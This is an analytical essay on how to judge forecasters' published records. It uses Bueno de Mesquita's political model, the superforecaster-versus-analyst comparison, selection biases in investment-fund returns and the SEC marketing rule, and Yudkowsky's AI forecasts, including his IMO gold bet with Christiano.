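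In reply, Bueno de Mesquita listed eighteen questions on which people had used the model, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what stand Pakistan would take on the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and whether the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These are clearly not easy questions, but the list omits the forecasts, and the CIA hasn't declassified their dates. The coup lasted three days, and predicting its failure on the first morning would have been much more impressive than predicting it on the third.

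### Forecasts published in advance

Bueno de Mesquita has better evidence than the CIA's. He says that he and others have published hundreds of forecasts from his models in peer-reviewed books and journals before anyone knew the outcomes, and he names thirteen articles and papers as examples. An author can't withdraw a published forecast when it fails. An independent panel could collect and grade all of these forecasts, as Albright's panel did with Kahn and Wiener's list.

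Most people hear about only a few successes. The host who introduced Bueno de Mesquita in Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* named four, including "the Tiananmen Square massacre". The nearest question on Bueno de Mesquita's own list is whether China would face significant internal political instability in 1989. If the host meant that forecast, it was a good one, but it predicted instability, not a massacre.

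Similarly, Science News credits Bueno de Mesquita with predicting, twelve years in advance, that China would reclaim Hong Kong. That dates the prediction to mid-1985, but Britain had already signed the treaty agreeing to the handover in December 1984. He and two co-authors published a book of political forecasts in 1985, and it may well have contained a harder prediction that later accounts left out. The Khomeini forecast holds up better. Five years before Khomeini died, Bueno de Mesquita named the two men who would succeed him, although Khomeini had designated someone else.

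Bueno de Mesquita finished the manuscript of *The Predictioneer's Game* in 2008, and in it he predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 would fail. He also made detailed predictions about Pakistan, Iran and Iraq. In an epilogue written in February 2010, he judged the Copenhagen and Pakistan predictions accurate and invited readers to make their own assessments. The forecasts were public and dated, but the best-known assessments of them are again his own.

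In July 2011, Cato Unbound published Bueno de Mesquita's account of a private forecast about Egypt. He said he had told an investment group on 5 May 2010 that President Mubarak's regime faced replacement in the coming year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell in February 2011 and the army took over. A Brotherhood candidate won the presidency in June 2012, so the first part of the forecast came true on time and the second a year late. To judge this forecast, we would need to know what else he told that group and his other clients.

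### Tests against a simple average

Tetlock also suspected that the model might do no better than averaging people's positions. In 2006 Robert Thomson and colleagues tested the original model on 162 European Union decisions, and Bueno de Mesquita reports that it did much worse there than in Feder's cases. In the same project, Christopher Achen averaged the governments' positions, weighting each by influence multiplied by salience. If three governments are at 20, 60 and 90 on the line, with weights of 50, 50 and 20, the forecast is (1,000 + 3,000 + 1,800) ÷ 120, or about 48. Achen found that this average did at least as well as every complex model in the study.

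Bueno de Mesquita replies that EU governments meet constantly and trade favours, and that he built his model for disputes in which players can coerce one another. His newer model adds a fourth number for each player, measuring how much that player prefers any agreement to holding firm, and makes players unsure whether their opponents are hawks or doves. The table shows how far, on average, the newer model's forecasts and the weighted average were from the outcome, in points on the line.

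| EU decisions | New model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with all four inputs | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| The same 9 without the fourth input | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

The new model looks better on median errors, beating the average in all four rows. The original model, reputed to be 90% accurate, missed by 21.5 points on the nine decisions, almost twice the weighted average's error. Bueno de Mesquita had good theoretical reasons for singling out the 37 decisions, but he ran these tests after the outcomes and the 2006 results were known, and nine decisions is a very small sample. He acknowledges that a newer model by Gerald Schneider and colleagues may do better still on EU decisions.

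He also used data from 1980 to forecast how democratic about a hundred countries would be in each year until 2008, and compared the forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. On a 100-point scale, the new model's average error was twice that of the no-change assumption in the 1980s (16 points against 8), but smaller in the 1990s (20 against 26) and after 2000 (19 against 29). That is respectable for such old data, but he already knew that the Cold War had ended and many countries had become more democratic. A rule that moved every country slightly towards democracy each year might also have beaten the no-change assumption.

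Outsiders can run the new model, because Bueno de Mesquita put versions of it online. Rebuilding it from his article would be harder, since he leaves out some of the rules for updating the players' numbers. Confidence in game theory generally isn't a reason to trust the model. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) found that game theorists predicted the outcomes of six conflicts better than people using unaided judgement, but worse than people acting out the parties' roles. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) covered eight conflicts and found that game theorists had no advantage over unaided judgement. The game theorists got 31% right, students 32% and the role players 62%. Neither study tested Bueno de Mesquita's model.

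### Where the 30% comes from

In a Washington Post column about the National Security Agency's mass surveillance (*More Chatter Than Needed*, 1 November 2013), David Ignatius argued that more secrets don't guarantee better predictions. As evidence, he wrote that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" with access to secret data. He attributed the general finding to an unnamed participant in the project and didn't say how many questions the 30% figure covered or how it was measured.

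Ignatius's sentence appears to compare the top of one group with the average of another. The best tenth of a school's pupils will outscore the average pupil at an equally good school.

Other writers repeated the figure. A prize essay from the U.S. Naval Institute quoted Ignatius, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) described the intelligence community's analysts as CIA analysts. If these later accounts all derive from Ignatius's column, they provide no additional evidence for the figure.

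In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked for the evidence. People usually cited a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for the government, and his colleagues. It compared the project's forecasts with those of a classified prediction market open to intelligence analysts, on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method had 0.15, about 35% lower.

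The two groups combined their forecasts differently, so the comparison doesn't measure the forecasters' skill alone. The project weighted individual forecasters' probabilities by past accuracy, then moved the combined result closer to 0 or 1. The project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when both groups used markets, but a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Leech and Yagudin therefore think part of the 35% came from the method of combining forecasts, and analysts might have closed much of the gap by using the same method. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though they replied that several other methods were within 2% of it.

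It was not a test of superforecasters either. Leech and Yagudin first wrote that it was. Then a reader, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. They checked with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and corrected their article. Their mistake was understandable, because Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who included leaders of the project, had written in 2017 that superforecasters beat US analysts by roughly 30%, and cited Goldstein.

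Goldstein's study can't fully explain Ignatius's figure either. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler, both of Good Judgment, said in a reply to the review that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. They suggest he may have seen the previous year's results, but they don't know. Christian Ruhl, a commenter on the review, says that someone leaked early results to Ignatius and that the intelligence community never denied the claim.

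Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, so they offer an indirect comparison. In the tournament's fourth year, a market of superforecasters did about as well as the project's best method, and in the third year that method beat the analysts by 34.7%. They infer that the superforecasters would presumably have beaten the analysts too. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from two different years and treats the lack of a statistically significant difference as evidence of equality.

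We also don't know how expert the analysts were on these questions. Ruhl points out that they chose what to forecast, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble for fun. On the wider question of whether good amateurs beat experts, Leech and Yagudin found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters were about 3% better.

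### Why the second year counts

The Good Judgment Project's own results are much easier to check, and its forecasting data is in a public archive at Harvard. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran its forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 with five competing teams. Thousands of people forecast for the project. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, the project was 35 to 72% more accurate than the other four teams. The tournament had over 100 questions in its second year and 161 in its third. Their deadlines were a month to a year away, so the results are weaker evidence about longer-range forecasts, such as those about AI.

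Each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. Slate Star Codex observes that this doesn't prove that a special kind of person exists, since 2% of any group will be in its top 2%. If 3,000 people answered every question by tossing coins, 60 of them would still be named superforecasters.

As with a streak, the test is how the 60 do the next year, because the luck that helped get them chosen doesn't carry over. Any lead they keep is due to skill. If the first year was all luck, the 60 will on average do no better than anyone else in the second, and only one or two will make the top 2% again. With normally distributed scores, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variation was luck, their average should fall to about 1.2 the next year.

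By Tetlock's account, about 70% of superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next, and Mellers and her colleagues wrote that superforecasters became more accurate. Luck can't account for this. Skill could, but so could learning from one another, since the project put superforecasters together in elite teams. To separate the two, the project could have left a randomly chosen half of each year's top 2% where they were. The correlations that Himmelstein and colleagues found between earlier and later accuracy suggest that individual skill partly persists.

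The project's margin over a control group also grew, from 60% in the first year to 78% in the second. NDU Press (2016) attributes these margins to the top forecasters. But a contest between teams would score each team's combined forecasts, and if the margins are based on those scores, some of the growth may have come from better ways of combining forecasts.

Researchers have retested Bueno de Mesquita's original model in this way. It did well against its rivals on European decisions in 1994, but it lost to a weighted average in the larger 2006 study.

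### What would settle the two claims

Feder's testimony makes it fairly likely that the model helped the CIA turn its analysts' knowledge into more precise forecasts, but it gives almost no support to the claim that the model is right 90% of the time where experts fail. Feder's case file would settle the matter if it listed every issue run through the model, with the date, the forecast, the outcome and the rule for calling a forecast "on target", along with the analysts' own forecasts from the same day on the same scale. Those forecasts would have to be numerical, because the score of a written analysis depends on who reads it. In one study that Leech and Yagudin describe, readers translated written intelligence analyses into probabilities, and the average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 across readers.

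An agency can allow this kind of check without publishing its secrets. *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014) describes how David Mandel and Alan Barnes graded more than 1,500 forecasts that an unnamed agency, presumably Canadian, made between March 2005 and December 2011. About three-quarters were right, which is less impressive than 90%, but we know how many forecasts the figure is based on.

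The 30% claim is weaker evidence about superforecasters than its fame suggests, because no published comparison tested them against analysts. Goldstein's result is still remarkable, because a well-run poll of people without security clearances beat a market of people who had them. An outsider would need records of each analyst's trades on the 139 questions to find out whether the people or the method made the difference. The project's half of the data is already public, but Good Judgment doesn't know which 139 of that year's 161 questions the analysts answered.

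## Investment managers: the measured size of selection and the rules against it

Researchers in finance have often been able to compare a published record with the full one behind it, which nobody outside the CIA can do for Feder's 90%. Funds calculate their returns at least monthly, and many of the poor ones survive in regulators' files and old copies of databases. Choosing what to show makes the average fund look better by under one percentage point a year to more than five, depending on the kind of fund and the kind of selection.

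### The best of ten accounts

Suppose a firm opens ten accounts and manages none of them with any skill. Each account's yearly return varies around the same average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Any one account has a 93.3% chance of finishing less than 30 points (1.5 standard deviations) above the average. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about half, so the best account has about an even chance of beating the average by at least 30 points. Its expected lead is about 31 points (1.54 standard deviations).

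If a firm with ten accounts closes nine and advertises the tenth, its advertisement will be accurate, but people who respond can expect only the average return.

Even over three years, the best of ten unskilled accounts should beat the average by about 18 points a year. Accounts at the same firm tend to hold similar investments, which reduces this lead. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.75, the expected lead in one year falls by half, to about 15 points. Luck of this size would make real skill hard to detect. By the standard used earlier for forecasters, demonstrating a true advantage of three points a year would take about 275 years.

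### Incubated mutual funds

Some mutual fund companies do something similar on purpose. They start several funds with their own money, run them privately for a few years, then open some to the public and close the rest. The industry calls this incubation. "You take 10 funds, one is going to hit," the finance professor Richard Evans says in Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*. He describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which had a historical return of 30%. Investors put over $2 billion into that fund, and its performance after it opened to the public was mediocre.

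Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk, but that this lead disappeared once the funds opened to the public. His study covered 1996 to 2005, when companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds. According to the Darden School of Business, including the incubation years overstated risk-adjusted returns by an average of 0.84 percentage points a year across all funds.

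Evans could study the failures because American mutual funds have to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, even if nobody outside the management company can buy the funds. A companion paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009), explains how he found the failed funds. He first looked for funds whose early returns had entered two commercial databases late and whose own management company had held more than a quarter of the shares in the meantime. He then searched the same companies' filings for funds that had closed while the company was still a major shareholder.

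The sample included 172 funds that companies had opened and 55 that they had closed. During incubation, the opened funds returned an average of 1.310% a month and the closed ones 0.176%, a gap of more than 13 percentage points a year. After adjusting for risk, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Evans concludes that companies chose funds by their total returns because many investors look at those. But only 20 of the closed funds had the twelve months of returns he needed for his main risk adjustments, so he could easily have missed a real difference.

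The companies opened about three-quarters of the incubated funds he found, which is much milder selection than picking one in ten. If companies had kept the best 76% of a group of unskilled funds, the survivors would have averaged about 0.4 standard deviations above the whole group, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. The true share may be lower, since a company that closed every fund it incubated would not have appeared in his sample. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, report that companies opened many incubated funds that had done badly. These tended to be in categories that were attracting a lot of money, which suggests that a good record was only one reason for opening a fund.

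Selection may not account for all 3.5 points either. The law-review article *Star Creation* mentions that some companies subsidise their incubated funds and stop once the public can buy them. Incubated funds also don't have to handle investors moving money in and out. Some of the early returns may therefore have been real but impossible to repeat with other people's money. Companies can defend incubation as a way to test a strategy at their own expense. That is a good reason to incubate funds, but not to withhold from buyers how many funds the company tested.

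### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions. Their managers report to commercial databases voluntarily, mainly to attract clients. This leads to two well-known biases. Survivorship bias arises when a database drops funds that have closed, since these have usually done badly. Backfill bias arises when a manager joins a database after a few good years and the database adds those years to his record. A manager whose first years were poor may never join.

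*Welcome to the Dark Side*, which covered 1994 to 2001, estimates the survivorship bias in hedge-fund data at about two percentage points a year, and at four to six points for small, young or heavily indebted funds. For mutual funds, where disclosure is compulsory, *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) cites estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points a year from ten-year samples.

Most databases have kept their dead funds since 1994, but survivorship bias can still enter them by accident. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010) found in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns* that TASS, a database popular with researchers, had merged with another database and had probably added only the funds still alive on 31 March 1999. These made up 60% of the funds added to TASS between April 1999 and November 2001. Their histories looked like ordinary records that began years earlier, and they inflated returns by more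 than five percentage points a year.

Backfill bias was harder to remove. *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds* (Fung and Hsieh, 2000), an early study of these biases, dropped the first twelve months of every fund's returns and estimated the backfill bias at 1.4 percentage points a year. Many later researchers also dropped the first year or two of returns.

Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, combined TASS with a second database, HFR, and checked this correction using the date each fund joined a database. The median fund had 16 months of backfilled returns, but one in ten had more than six years, so cutting a fixed period left most of the backfill in place. The table gives average yearly returns from 1994 to 2015.

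| Returns kept | Share still backfilled | Average yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 10.26% |
| All but the first 12 months | 33% | 9.24% |
| All but the first 24 months | 29% | 8.82% |
| All but the first 36 months | 26% | 8.59% |
| Only those after the fund joined | 0% | 5.89% |

Compounded over the 22 years, the full record turns $100 into $786, and the record without backfill turns it into $315.

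The 4.4-point gap is probably somewhat too large. Almost all the returns for 1994 and 1995 were backfilled, so the clean averages for those years depend on very few funds, and the 1994 average is a loss of 16%. Without those two years, the gap is about three points, which is still a large part of a 10% return.

Jorion and Schwarz found that managers took more risk after joining, so a cut in risk doesn't explain their lower returns. Their funds moved more closely with the rest of the market, and the average return beyond what their investing style would explain fell from 0.79% a month to −0.11%. Jorion and Schwarz attribute the earlier success mostly to luck.

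Estimates of backfill also differ because researchers measure different things. One study that Jorion and Schwarz cite found that backfilled returns were 7.3 points a year higher than later ones. The effect on the whole record is that difference multiplied by the backfilled share, so if 40% of the record is backfilled, the average rises by about 2.9 points a year.

The hedge fund returns recorded for a given year also look better in later versions of the databases, because managers who join later add their earlier results. In the 2006 edition of TASS, 6% of the returns for 2005 were backfilled. In the databases in 2016, the figure was 41%.

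Backfill had also misled researchers about which funds were good. The apparent advantage of small and young funds over large and old ones largely disappeared when Jorion and Schwarz kept only the returns from after each fund had joined the database. Fees didn't predict what clients earned after a fund joined. High-fee funds had seemed better because managers with good backfilled returns set higher fees when they joined.

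In TASS, the quarter of funds with the best recent returns still beat the worst quarter by 1.83 points over the next three months with backfilled returns excluded. An earlier paper by the same two researchers found that backfilled returns also help predict later ones. A selected record can therefore be informative, as long as readers don't take its average at face value.

### Newsletters

Investment newsletters are more like the forecasters in this report than funds are, because they publish advice and often don't manage any money. The *Hulbert Financial Digest* subscribed to many newsletters and recorded their advice as it arrived, so publishers couldn't later remove failures from its record.

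John Graham and Campbell Harvey used these records in a 1996 study of market timing. They took 237 newsletters that recommended a mix of shares and cash between 1980 and 1992, and worked out what a reader would have earned by following each one. They compared this with the return on an equally volatile fixed mix. Only a few newsletters did better, and we would expect some of the 237 to do so by luck.

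### What the marketing rule requires

Since November 2022, American investment advisers have had to follow the SEC's marketing rule, Rule 206(4)-1, which governs their advertising. The regulation it replaced dated from 1961 and banned testimonials outright. To counter cherry-picking, the old regulation also required advisers who advertised profitable past recommendations to provide, or offer to provide, a list of all the recommendations they had made over at least the past year.

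The new rule allows testimonials but requires the advertisement to state clearly whether the speaker is a client, whether the adviser paid for the statement and what conflicts of interest the speaker has. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how far to trust the speaker, but not to learn how many other clients were disappointed. The rule also forbids misleading advertisements in general, though the SEC said advisers needn't print a negative testimonial for every positive one.

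For numerical results, the rule is closer to the old one. If an adviser shows returns for only some of a portfolio's investments, which the rule calls extracted performance, he must provide the whole portfolio's results or offer to do so promptly. If he advertises one of several similar portfolios, he must include the others unless omitting them doesn't materially improve the advertised results. The periods he chooses must also be fair and balanced.

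In March 2025 the SEC's staff relaxed their reading of the rule. They had previously expected advisers to deduct fees from every extract, which is awkward because clients pay fees on the portfolio as a whole. Advisers may now show an extract without deducting fees if they display the whole portfolio's returns, before and after fees, at least as prominently and for a period that includes the extract's entire period. Under the rule itself, advisers can just offer to send the whole portfolio's returns, but those who use this exception must show them with the extract.

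Hypothetical performance covers results that none of the adviser's actual portfolios achieved, such as backtests, which apply a strategy to past prices the adviser already knows. An adviser who presents such results needs procedures to ensure they are relevant to the people who will see them, and must explain the assumptions and their limitations. In practice, this makes it hard to put a backtest on a public website.

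The SEC's first case under the rule, in August 2023, was against Titan Global Capital Management, which had advertised annualised returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that the strategy's first three weeks of results would continue for a year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to that figure. Titan paid more than $1 million to settle this and other charges, without admitting or denying them. A month later the SEC fined nine firms a total of $850,000 for showing hypothetical performance on their websites without the required procedures.

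The marketing rule covers advertisements for advisers' own services and private funds, but not for mutual funds, which other regulations cover. So it doesn't resolve the complaint in *Star Creation* that the SEC lets companies open their best incubated funds without telling buyers how they chose them. The rule also doesn't cover most newsletters, because the US Supreme Court decided in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that someone who publishes genuine, impersonal advice for the general public is not an investment adviser under the relevant law.

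### Composites

The CFA Institute, a professional association for investment managers, maintains a voluntary code called the Global Investment Performance Standards. A firm that follows the code must group its accounts into composites, each containing all the accounts with a similar strategy. Every fee-paying client account that the firm is free to manage must belong to at least one composite. When clients leave, their accounts' past results stay in the composite. The firm can't move an account to another composite just because it did badly.

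If our firm put its ten accounts into one composite, it would have to report their combined return. The expected lead over the average would be zero, compared with 31 points for the best account alone. Luck would still affect the composite's return, with a standard deviation of about six points if the accounts were independent and of equal size.

The standards still allow a firm with ten strategies to advertise its best composite. But the firm must give prospective clients a list of its composites if they ask, so they can find out that there are ten. It must also disclose when it created each composite, which helps clients notice one that the firm defined after seeing the results. The standards recommend an outside check of the firm's procedures but don't require it.

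### What a forecaster can copy

A forecaster with no clients and no regulator could adopt most of these remedies with little effort. The most useful is probably the composite. A blogger could announce that his record will include every forecast he posts from today on that has a probability and a deadline. Forecasts he later retracted would stay in the record, as closed accounts stay in a composite. If he wanted to advertise his election forecasts separately, he could show the full record beside them.

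He could also leave out every forecast from before the day he announces his record, as Jorion and Schwarz (2019) recommend leaving out a fund's returns from before it joined a database. This would discard some honest successes, but people are more likely to start keeping score after a good run, so the earlier forecasts would tend to overstate his skill. If he quotes an admirer who is a friend or a paying subscriber, he could say so. And he could label as hypothetical any claim about what his method would have predicted.

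None of this proves that the forecaster has included everything. Evans found the closed funds because the law had required somebody to file their results, but a forecast in a deleted post leaves no such record. A subscriber can get around this by logging forecasts as they appear, as the *Hulbert Financial Digest* did. Old copies can also help. In 2011, TASS stopped recording the dates when funds joined its database, and Jorion and Schwarz reconstructed almost 6,000 of the missing dates by checking which monthly copy each fund first appeared in. Someone could do the same for a forecaster with archived copies of a website.

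The comparison with finance fails when somebody has to grade the forecasts. A fund that bought a share at $50 and sold it at $40 lost 20% on it, and its manager can't dispute that. Finance still requires some judgement, because people disagree about how to adjust for risk and how to value assets that rarely trade. But even a composite that included every forecast would have no agreed score if the forecasts were as vague as "the coalition will be in serious trouble by spring".

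A fund's return also reflects all its manager's decisions, weighted by how much money he put behind each one. If he has no opinion and holds cash, the return on the cash still counts, whereas a forecaster with no opinion can say nothing and leave his average unchanged. A list of forecasts also doesn't show which ones mattered. A hundred accurate forecasts about quarterly sales may hide one disastrous forecast about a war, but a manager who had bet most of his fund on peace would see the loss in his next monthly return.

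## Eliezer Yudkowsky: claims of foresight without a list of forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer who, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than anyone to develop and popularise the worry that a superhumanly intelligent AI might kill everyone. By 2022 he thought this was nearly certain. Many people take his view seriously partly because they believe he saw the importance of AI long before others. But he has no equivalent of Kurzweil's numbered predictions or a fund's monthly returns, so his record is mostly testimonial.

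### What Yudkowsky claims

In May 2022, forecasters on Metaculus sharply brought forward their date for "weakly general" AI after DeepMind published Gato, a single system that handled both language and games. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction, in which he described a life spent watching other people change their minds "in excruciatingly predictable directions" six years after he had changed his. He also told the AI researcher Paul Christiano, "I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate." In that 2008 debate, he and Hanson, an economist, argued about whether AI would advance so abruptly that one small project could overtake the rest of the world.

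Jotto999 originally wrote that Yudkowsky had claimed a great forecasting record. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had not said so in either remark, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo interprets Yudkowsky as thinking he understands AI better than the Metaculus forecasters do, which someone can believe without having any scores to support it.

The remark about Metaculus would have been easy to test without waiting for advanced AI to arrive. If other people's opinions move predictably, Yudkowsky could have written down where the Metaculus median would be in three years. He might have done well, since one forecaster on the question recalls that the median was 2042 before Gato, and Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028 in July 2026. But a single prediction that the median would move earlier has about an even chance of being right by luck,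 so he would have needed to say how much earlier.

The same forecaster also had a reason for waiting. He doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system, as the question required. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his own date from 2034 to 2026.

### Who won the debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's supporters can point to some bad forecasts by Hanson. He expected AI to learn to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could make sense of ordinary human writing. Large language models made sense of ordinary writing first. Christiano, who has often disagreed with Yudkowsky, thinks Hanson's method of forecasting AI was also poor. Hanson had asked experts how far their fields had come towards human-level performance in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers. One put progress in reasoning by analogy at 5%. When Christiano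 tried ten of that field's standard letter puzzles on an OpenAI model in 2022, it got nine right.

But the debate was mainly about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world, and on this Christiano thinks events have favoured Hanson. His reasons were that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts and that progress depended largely on scale and engineering. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website hosting the discussion, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Ten months later another commenter counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

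Who won the debate depends on whether one counts the misses about CYC and timelines, which favor Yudkowsky, or the size of AI projects, which favors Hanson. Neither debater said in 2008 which would decide it. Christiano said during the argument that it mostly reinforced Jotto999's point about the need for actual predictions.

### Four demands

Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can predict when, and reminds everyone of his warning after each fall in the market. Forecasters who want credit, he writes, should meet four demands:

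- They register their forecasts in advance.
- They describe events so clearly that people will agree on whether they happened.
- They give probabilities.
- They make enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

The last demand isn't strict enough, because forecasters also have to show every forecast they made.

Yudkowsky has given reasons for not publishing a list of forecasts. He considers naming particular years "cognitively harmful", and he worries that turning his intuitions into probabilities would make them worse. He also thinks that dwelling on dates is bad for people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour implies a median "well before 2050" for advanced AI, but that hardly distinguishes him from the Metaculus forecasters, who were at 2042 on their easier question.

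Jotto999 replies that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky can't find out whether his intuitions are any good without testing them. He also doubts that someone who tells readers they are doomed is protecting their mental health. Yudkowsky's worry about dates for advanced AI may be sincere and even right, but it doesn't explain why he couldn't forecast smaller things, such as next year's benchmark results. Jotto999 has heard the objection that such short-term forecasts can't show how well someone forecasts decades ahead. He accepts that a good record over three years may not carry over to thirty, but he still expects better long-range forecasts from people who are calibrated over three years than from people who aren't.

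### Credit for being early

Kokotajlo thinks Yudkowsky deserves credit for judgements that no scoring rule would cover. As he remembers it, around 2012 most people who discussed human-level AI thought it would never matter or was 50 to 100 years away. Yudkowsky said it was extremely important and would come sooner than they thought. By 2022 Kokotajlo considered human-level AI likely to arrive in the 2020s or 2030s.

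This argument has some merit, because when nearly everyone disagrees with a forecast, we know roughly what other informed people expected, a baseline that Kurzweil's graders lacked. A broad judgement that was unpopular at the time can therefore be better evidence of foresight than a precise one that everybody shared.

In June 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to others who are smart and have thought about it for a long time. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people without embarrassing failures have mostly avoided making big claims. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but he thinks the main use of deferring to someone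 is to learn which ideas to take seriously, since there are far too many to examine them all.

Ngo also counts it in Yudkowsky's favour that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly towards his views. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many members changed their views after reading Yudkowsky.

Garfinkel replies that being first with an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of it. For example, the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the most reliable judge of whether it is true. People can be early because they are too confident before the evidence is in. Garfinkel would still give pioneers somewhat more weight than other people, all else being equal. He and Ngo are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's early work is a good reason to read his arguments, but it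 is little evidence of whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 99%, which a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics may need to know.

### A list of misses

Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky consists of six examples:

1. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction.
2. In 2001 his institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
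3. In the 2008 debate he expected a small team with little computing power to set off an explosion in AI capability.
4. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps.
5. In 2016 he relied on a mathematical argument about rational choice that other researchers later criticised.
6. He never seems to have acknowledged this mixed record.

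Garfinkel calls only the first two "fairly clearcut". The third is the debate with Hanson again, which Yudkowsky counts among his successes.

Garfinkel headed the list "some cherry-picked examples" and warned that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky's readers already respected him greatly and often heard about his successes. He later explained that he had read many old papers and mailing lists, come away with a poor impression, and picked the examples that "immediately came to mind". He regretted leaving this explanation out of the post and said he might drop the fifth example.

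Selection weakens a list of misses as evidence, just as it weakens a list of hits. Suppose a forecaster has made twenty yes-or-no forecasts and an opponent publishes six that failed. If the forecaster is right 70% of the time, the chance that he has at least six failures is 0.58. If he is flipping a coin, it is 0.98. The opponent's list therefore favours the coin-flipper by a factor of only 1.7. Ten hits picked from twenty forecasts would favour the skilled forecaster by the same factor. If the six failures were the entire record, the factor favouring the coin-flipper would be 21. If they were picked from forty forecasts, it would be about 1.01.

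Garfinkel could answer that his examples are meant to show that Yudkowsky was overconfident, not that he had a low hit rate. A few failed predictions made at 99% confidence would be strong evidence of overconfidence, even if a hostile critic had selected them. But Yudkowsky, like Kurzweil, didn't attach probabilities to his early predictions, and the dates in the 2001 passage were presented as a guess that depended on funding.

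Several people complained that the nanotechology forecast was the work of a twenty-year-old, and compared it to a silly school essay. Yudkowsky himself has disowned his writing from before 2003. Garfinkel had acknowledged Yudkowsky's age in the post, but thought the example informative because the belief closely resembled Yudkowsky's present one about AI. He added later that few people that age found an organisation and spend years on such a prediction. That is a good reason to include the forecast, even if disowning it may show that Yudkowsky has learned something since.

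Garfinkel admits that someone might be able to write a similar list about any public intellectual. To find out, a person with no stake in the argument could search the early writings of several prominent AI researchers in the same way and see whether the list about Yudkowsky stands out.

### Sixteen per cent against eight

Yudkowsky and Christiano once gave different probabilities for a question that has since been resolved. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. A reader mentioned that Metaculus gave about an 8% chance of a strict version of this happening by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his probability was "at least 16%". Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%.

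Christiano set out the terms of the bet early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits, and its makers had to build it before that Olympiad. Yudkowsky had put the chance at "at least" 16%, which would have let him claim more credit for a success without risking more on a failure. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure and then treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

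Yudkowsky and Christiano still differed on the terms. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's definition required an AI built before the July contest. In the comments on a public prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion. The difference turned out not to matter, because Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results at the 2025 Olympiad. According to a reader of Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

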